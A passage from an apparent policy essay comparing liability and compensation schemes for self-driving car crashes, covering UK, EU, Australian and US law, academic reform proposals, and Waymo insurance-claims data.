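Better regulation would address Schellekens' 2015 complaint that the rules for automated cars were not ready. But he also wanted it to be possible to act against a manufacturer whose cars met every formal standard and were still unsafe. This would still be needed in some cases, since no regulator can test every traffic situation in advance.

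### Three contemporary proposals

Three American proposals from the same period would each change a different part of the system. Pearl's *Compensation at the Crossroads* proposes a fund for victims of crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles. She argues that neither negligence law nor product liability is yet well suited to these crashes, and that this affects whether manufacturers can afford to produce the vehicles.

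As *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains, Pearl draws on earlier American funds, such as those for the victims of the 11 September attacks and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Joining her fund would be voluntary. Victims could apply to it and would give up their right to sue only if they accepted its award. The fund would cover injuries and deaths but not property damage. Manufacturers that joined would pay their share of a sales tax on autonomous vehicles, share data and take part in programmes to improve the design of their cars.

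If our cyclist accepted an award, she would be fully compensated for her injuries and could not sue the manufacturer. Motor insurers would also lose their right to pursue the manufacturer, although an insurer that had already paid her €30,000 could claim that amount back from her award. A sales tax depends on how many cars a manufacturer sells rather than how often they crash, so it gives manufacturers little financial reason to prevent accidents. Pearl's fund therefore relies on the data sharing and the design programmes to make the cars safer. This was less of a problem for the earlier funds, because each dealt with a single disaster that had already happened.

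Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would instead make manufacturers directly responsible. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they argue that rules about careless driving and defective products will become outdated once highly automated vehicles are common. Under their replacement, manufacturer enterprise responsibility, the manufacturer would be responsible for injuries without anyone having to prove negligence or a defect. They also question whether the law should still calculate full compensation separately for every victim, so our cyclist might receive less than €100,000.

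Abraham and Rabin's proposal would settle liability in advance, because the manufacturer would always be liable. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to prevent accidents, but it would also expose them to the costs that Schellekens wanted insurance to soften. Abraham and Rabin intend the proposal for a time when self-driving vehicles are already widespread, so it offers little help with the early launches that Schellekens feared liability would delay.

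Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, concentrates on prevention. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he argues that no conventional rule of individual or manufacturer liability would reduce accident risks well once all cars are autonomous. He proposes a form of strict liability in which damages go to the state rather than the victim. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) describes this as in effect a Pigouvian tax on accidents, a tax that makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

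When two autonomous cars collide, each side's incentive to take precautions depends on who receives the liability payments. Suppose each side suffers a loss of €50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other €50,000, so each ends up €50,000 worse off, although preventing the crash would have saved €100,000 in total. If the payments go to the state instead, each side bears its own loss and also pays for the other's. Each then faces the full €100,000 and has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than that.

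Shavell's rule would make those responsible for the cars pay the state for an accident, but it would not compensate anyone. Our cyclist would need first-party insurance or generous social insurance to cover her €100,000 loss, even though the state would have collected the same amount for her injury.

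## 2018 to 2026: what lawmakers chose and what crash claims show

Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in July 2018, before Britain had any self-driving cars to insure and three months before Schellekens' article appeared. The part on self-driving cars took effect in England, Wales and Scotland in April 2021. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the Act was meant to close a gap in insurance. Third-party insurance pays only what somebody owes, so it may pay nothing when a car has no driver.

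### How a claim works under the 2018 Act

Suppose a car is driving itself through Leeds when it hits a cyclist. She claims directly from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was on the government's list of automated vehicles, that it was driving itself on a road or other public place, and that it at least partly caused the accident that injured her. She does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If the car is uninsured, its owner has to pay instead.

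The person in the front seat can claim too, unlike the driver under an ordinary British policy. The 2018 Act bars that claim if the accident was wholly due to the person negligently letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. An insurer may also refuse to cover customers who alter the software against the terms of the policy or fail to install updates they should know are critical for safety.

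The insurer pays for injuries and up to £1.2 million of property damage, but not for damage to the self-driving car itself. Once a judgment, arbitration award or binding agreement has set the amount, the insurer has two years to claim against anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer or another driver. If it recovers more than it paid her, she gets the difference.

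Goudkamp suspects that insurers will mostly use this right against other drivers, because a British insurer will pay if the claim succeeds. Morgan hoped insurers would use it to keep manufacturers careful. If Goudkamp is right, insurers will put little pressure on manufacturers, and motorists will pay most of the cost of faulty software through their premiums.

The government had also considered first-party insurance for all vehicles, self-driving or not, so that injured people would claim from their own insurers. It rejected this in 2016 as "too disruptive and costly at this stage". That is understandable, since every motorist's policy would have had to change to accommodate cars that were not yet on sale. But the objection is weaker against first-party insurance for automated cars alone, which Schellekens had suggested in 2015. Goudkamp thinks several options received too little attention,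 including this one, a public compensation fund and a tax on sales of automated vehicles.

### Whether the Act is a no-fault scheme

Goudkamp agrees with Morgan that the British law imposes strict liability, whereas Schellekens reportedly counts it as a no-fault scheme. The cover for the person in the front seat supports Schellekens' label because it works much like first-party insurance. The insurer pays its own customer even if nobody else did anything wrong.

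Compensation also still depends on whether the victim was at fault. If the cyclist's losses come to £100,000, but she was riding at night without lights and a court reduces her compensation by a quarter, the insurer pays £75,000. New Zealand's scheme, by contrast, covers even a driver who caused the crash by glancing at her phone.

This reduction is awkward to calculate because a court normally compares the victim's carelessness with the defendant's, and here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing careless. Under the Act, the court must use the reduction that would apply in a claim against some other person, but the Act doesn't identify that person. Goudkamp thinks the court may have to imagine a human who drove the way the car did. A judge could therefore assess the car's driving by human standards in a claim that was supposed to avoid the question of fault.

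The parties may also disagree about who was driving. If the insurer can show that the person in the front seat had taken over from the car, that person loses the right to claim, and the cyclist has to prove that they were careless. The same insurer covers both the human and the car, so the victim does not have to wait while two companies blame each other. But the insurer still has a reason to argue that the human was driving, especially if the crash happened while control was passing between the human and the car.

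A more serious gap concerns cars that a human has to supervise. Under the Act, a car is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it. Goudkamp imagines a pedestrian hit because of a defect in a supervised car whose driver was paying attention but had no time to react. The pedestrian has no claim under the Act or against the driver, who was not at fault. That leaves a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the slow and expensive process that the Act was meant to spare victims.

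Schellekens's 2022 article *Human–machine interaction in self-driving vehicles* looks at how people and automated cars share the driving from the perspective of product liability. He evidently didn't think no-fault compensation had made product liability redundant. For a victim of a supervised car in Britain, product liability may be the only law that helps.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's second law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, mainly governs which cars may drive themselves and what the companies behind them must do. The bill replaced the government's list with a formal authorisation process but, as Morgan notes, otherwise left the 2018 compensation rules unchanged.

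Our cyclist would still claim from the insurer, even though two new kinds of company take on legal duties: the one responsible for the self-driving system and the one that operates a service with no human in charge. Press coverage can give a different impression, as when Garlick, in *Who pays when no-one drives?*, quotes Ben Gardner, a lawyer at Shoosmiths, as saying that liability will attach to these companies. Gardner also expects that an insurer will always have a third party to pursue if no human is liable, but Morgan's analysis of such claims suggests otherwise.

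The 2024 Act may help insurers get evidence. It provides for independent accident investigators, and Garlick reports that it can be a crime for a company to mislead them or withhold information. Gardner expects every self-driving car to carry a recorder that can identify a software or sensor fault, though he says companies worry about revealing trade secrets.

Much of this is not yet in operation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies have been able to apply for permits to run self-driving passenger services since 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, they may no longer market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving. Most of the remaining framework depended on secondary legislation in July 2026, and Garlick reports that full implementation is not expected before late 2027.

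The government has also drafted the safety principles for authorising self-driving cars, and consulted on them until September 2026. They would require a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard seems to fall between Schellekens' two thresholds, since such a driver is better than average but not necessarily the best. A clear standard could reduce the uncertainty that he thought kept manufacturers waiting, although a manufacturer whose car meets it might still lose a product liability claim after a crash.

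London's first self-driving taxis do not yet test either law. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows an Uber driver with his hands ready to intervene. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that no one has used the new permit route yet. If the driver has to monitor the car, a cyclist hit by one of these taxis would need to prove that someone was at fault or that the car was defective.

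### The European Union revises product liability

Unlike Britain, which changed who pays the victim first but left its product liability law as it was, the EU replaced its 1985 product liability directive with Directive 2024/2853 and left the first payment to each country's motor insurance rules.

The new directive settles the old argument about whether software is a product. Dogan (2026) explains in *Liability for Harm Caused by the Decision-Making System of Autonomous Vehicles* that the directive expressly includes software and makes more parties potentially liable, so victims can more easily find someone to claim against when a car combines systems from several companies.

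It also means that a manufacturer can no longer defend itself by showing that the car was sound when it went on the market if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update that the car needed to stay safe. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after the sale.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps them do so. If the cyclist in the earlier example, whom a self-driving car failed to recognise at dusk, makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's records of the crash. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction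 in normal use, or that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

In technically complex cases, courts also presume a defect if the cyclist shows that one is likely and would face excessive difficulties in proving it, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, unless a member state has removed it.

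Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so courts will have to apply both sets of rules for years.

An insurer that has paid a victim and taken over the claim can also use the new rules. This strengthens the recourse Schellekens wanted to keep, but victims have no less reason to sue manufacturers themselves. Someone hurt in a Dutch collision between two cars, for example, now has a better chance of winning a claim against a manufacturer. If Schellekens was right about the chilling effect, the directive could make it worse in countries that do not also improve their insurance. The directive could equally lead manufacturers to fix faults sooner, since they remain responsible for their updates.

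### Australia and the United States keep their existing systems

Each Australian state and territory has its own compulsory insurance scheme for people hurt in motor accidents. Some of these schemes require someone to be at fault, and many of their rules assume a human driver. The National Transport Commission's *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019) therefore considered six ways to deal with injuries caused by an automated driving system:

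- leave the law unchanged;
- exclude these injuries from the existing schemes;
- extend the existing schemes to cover them;
- create a separate scheme for automated vehicles;
- set national minimum benchmarks;
- let private insurers cover all of a vehicle's liabilities under one policy.

The commission received 25 submissions, and almost all supported extending the existing schemes. This would give injured people a single place to claim and quick treatment, whatever kind of car had hit them. Costs could have been kept within the self-driving industry, but the commission thought a separate scheme would make it hard to compensate victims of automated and conventional cars equally. Respondents also saw little need for radical change while there were so few automated cars.

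Australia's transport ministers accepted the recommendation in August 2019, agreeing that nobody should be better or worse off because a machine was driving instead of a human. In states that pay without proof of fault, victims of self-driving cars would be paid on the same terms as victims of human drivers, while fault-based states would need some legal equivalent of a careless driver. Britain's 2018 Act departs from this principle by giving victims of self-driving cars an easier claim.

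The main worry was that motorists and insurers would subsidise manufacturers' faulty products. The ministers therefore asked the states to review insurers' rights of recourse before extending the schemes. The National Transport Commission also discussed a pool funded by the companies likely to be responsible for faults. The consultancy PwC thought this option might have scored best if the commission had assessed it separately, but it was unclear how much each company should contribute. RACQ, a motoring club, warned that the pool would need enough capital to pay for a defect across a whole fleet.

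State and territory parliaments were due to legislate by late 2021, subject to progress on other reforms, but the federal government was still consulting on the national safety law for automated vehicles in 2024.

For *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (2020), Stanley, Grisé and Anderson asked 43 experts from 35 organisations about possible insurance systems for self-driving cars. One was a national no-fault scheme for the United States, modelled on the country's programmes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. In 16 of the 22 American interviews, the experts rated it unlikely to succeed, and in none did they rate it likely. Many of the experts feared that it would protect irresponsible manufacturers and remove their reason to make safer cars. Others doubted that Congress would pass it or that the federal government could run it.

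State no-fault insurance, which 12 states then had, did somewhat better. Interviewees rated it likely to succeed in five interviews and unlikely to in nine. Critics pointed to fraud, high premiums and a weaker incentive for manufacturers. Some manufacturers liked the idea, and one interviewee called it "remarkably good" because victims would not have to work out which of many components had failed. But Stanley and colleagues found that even people who saw these benefits did not think it was realistic.

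Fleet insurance was the favourite, rated likely to succeed in 14 interviews. Under this model, the company that runs the cars buys insurance for all of them or covers the losses itself, so an injured person can claim through an existing process. The interviewees were predicting which model would succeed, which may not be the one that would work best. They included insurers and manufacturers with a stake in the outcome, and an insurance association and the insurer Travelers helped fund the research. Still, the objection about incentives, which Schellekens also has to answer, came up repeatedly.

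### What claims against driverless cars show

The best claims data come from Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same areas, using Swiss Re data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

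| Type of claim | Expected for human drivers over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% fewer |

Newer human-driven cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, so the team also compared Waymo with only recent models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. An earlier study by Waymo and Swiss Re had found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about four over that distance.

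Two injury claims is a small number, so the true average over the same distance could be as high as about seven, with the lower count due to chance. Even seven would be far fewer than the 26 expected of human drivers. Deaths are harder to assess because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. Its cars also record their surroundings in detail, which might discourage weak claims that people would have made against a human driver. But some people may be more willing to claim against a rich company. Neither effect seems likely to explain a difference this large.

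The study comes close to the measure Schellekens proposed in 2015, insurers' payouts per kilometre, but it counts claims rather than money. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared. If Waymo's average injury claim cost five times as much as a human driver's, its total injury payouts would be 62% lower rather than 92%. The average would have to be 13 times as high to cancel out the advantage.

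That could happen over a short period. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Press reports put the settlement at $8 million to $12 million, as much as hundreds of ordinary injury claims combined. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo's figures therefore can't be generalized to all self-driving cars.

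Looking at severity separately, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. This makes it less likely that Waymo has replaced many minor crashes with a few severe ones, one of the dangers Schellekens saw in relying on total payouts.

Insurers also cannot use these figures directly to set premiums for a no-fault scheme, because third-party claims mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. Under Swedish-style insurance, Waymo's insurer would also pay for passengers hurt when a human driver hit a Waymo car, and for pedestrians who caused their own accidents. Its payouts would be higher than under liability insurance, although it might recover some of the money from other drivers' insurers.

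The studies offer even less evidence about which liability rule is best. Waymo drove all 25.3 million miles in Arizona, California and Texas, where injured people can sue under ordinary liability law. Without a Waymo fleet under a no-fault scheme to compare, we cannot tell whether the threat of lawsuits made its cars safer, delayed their launch, or both.
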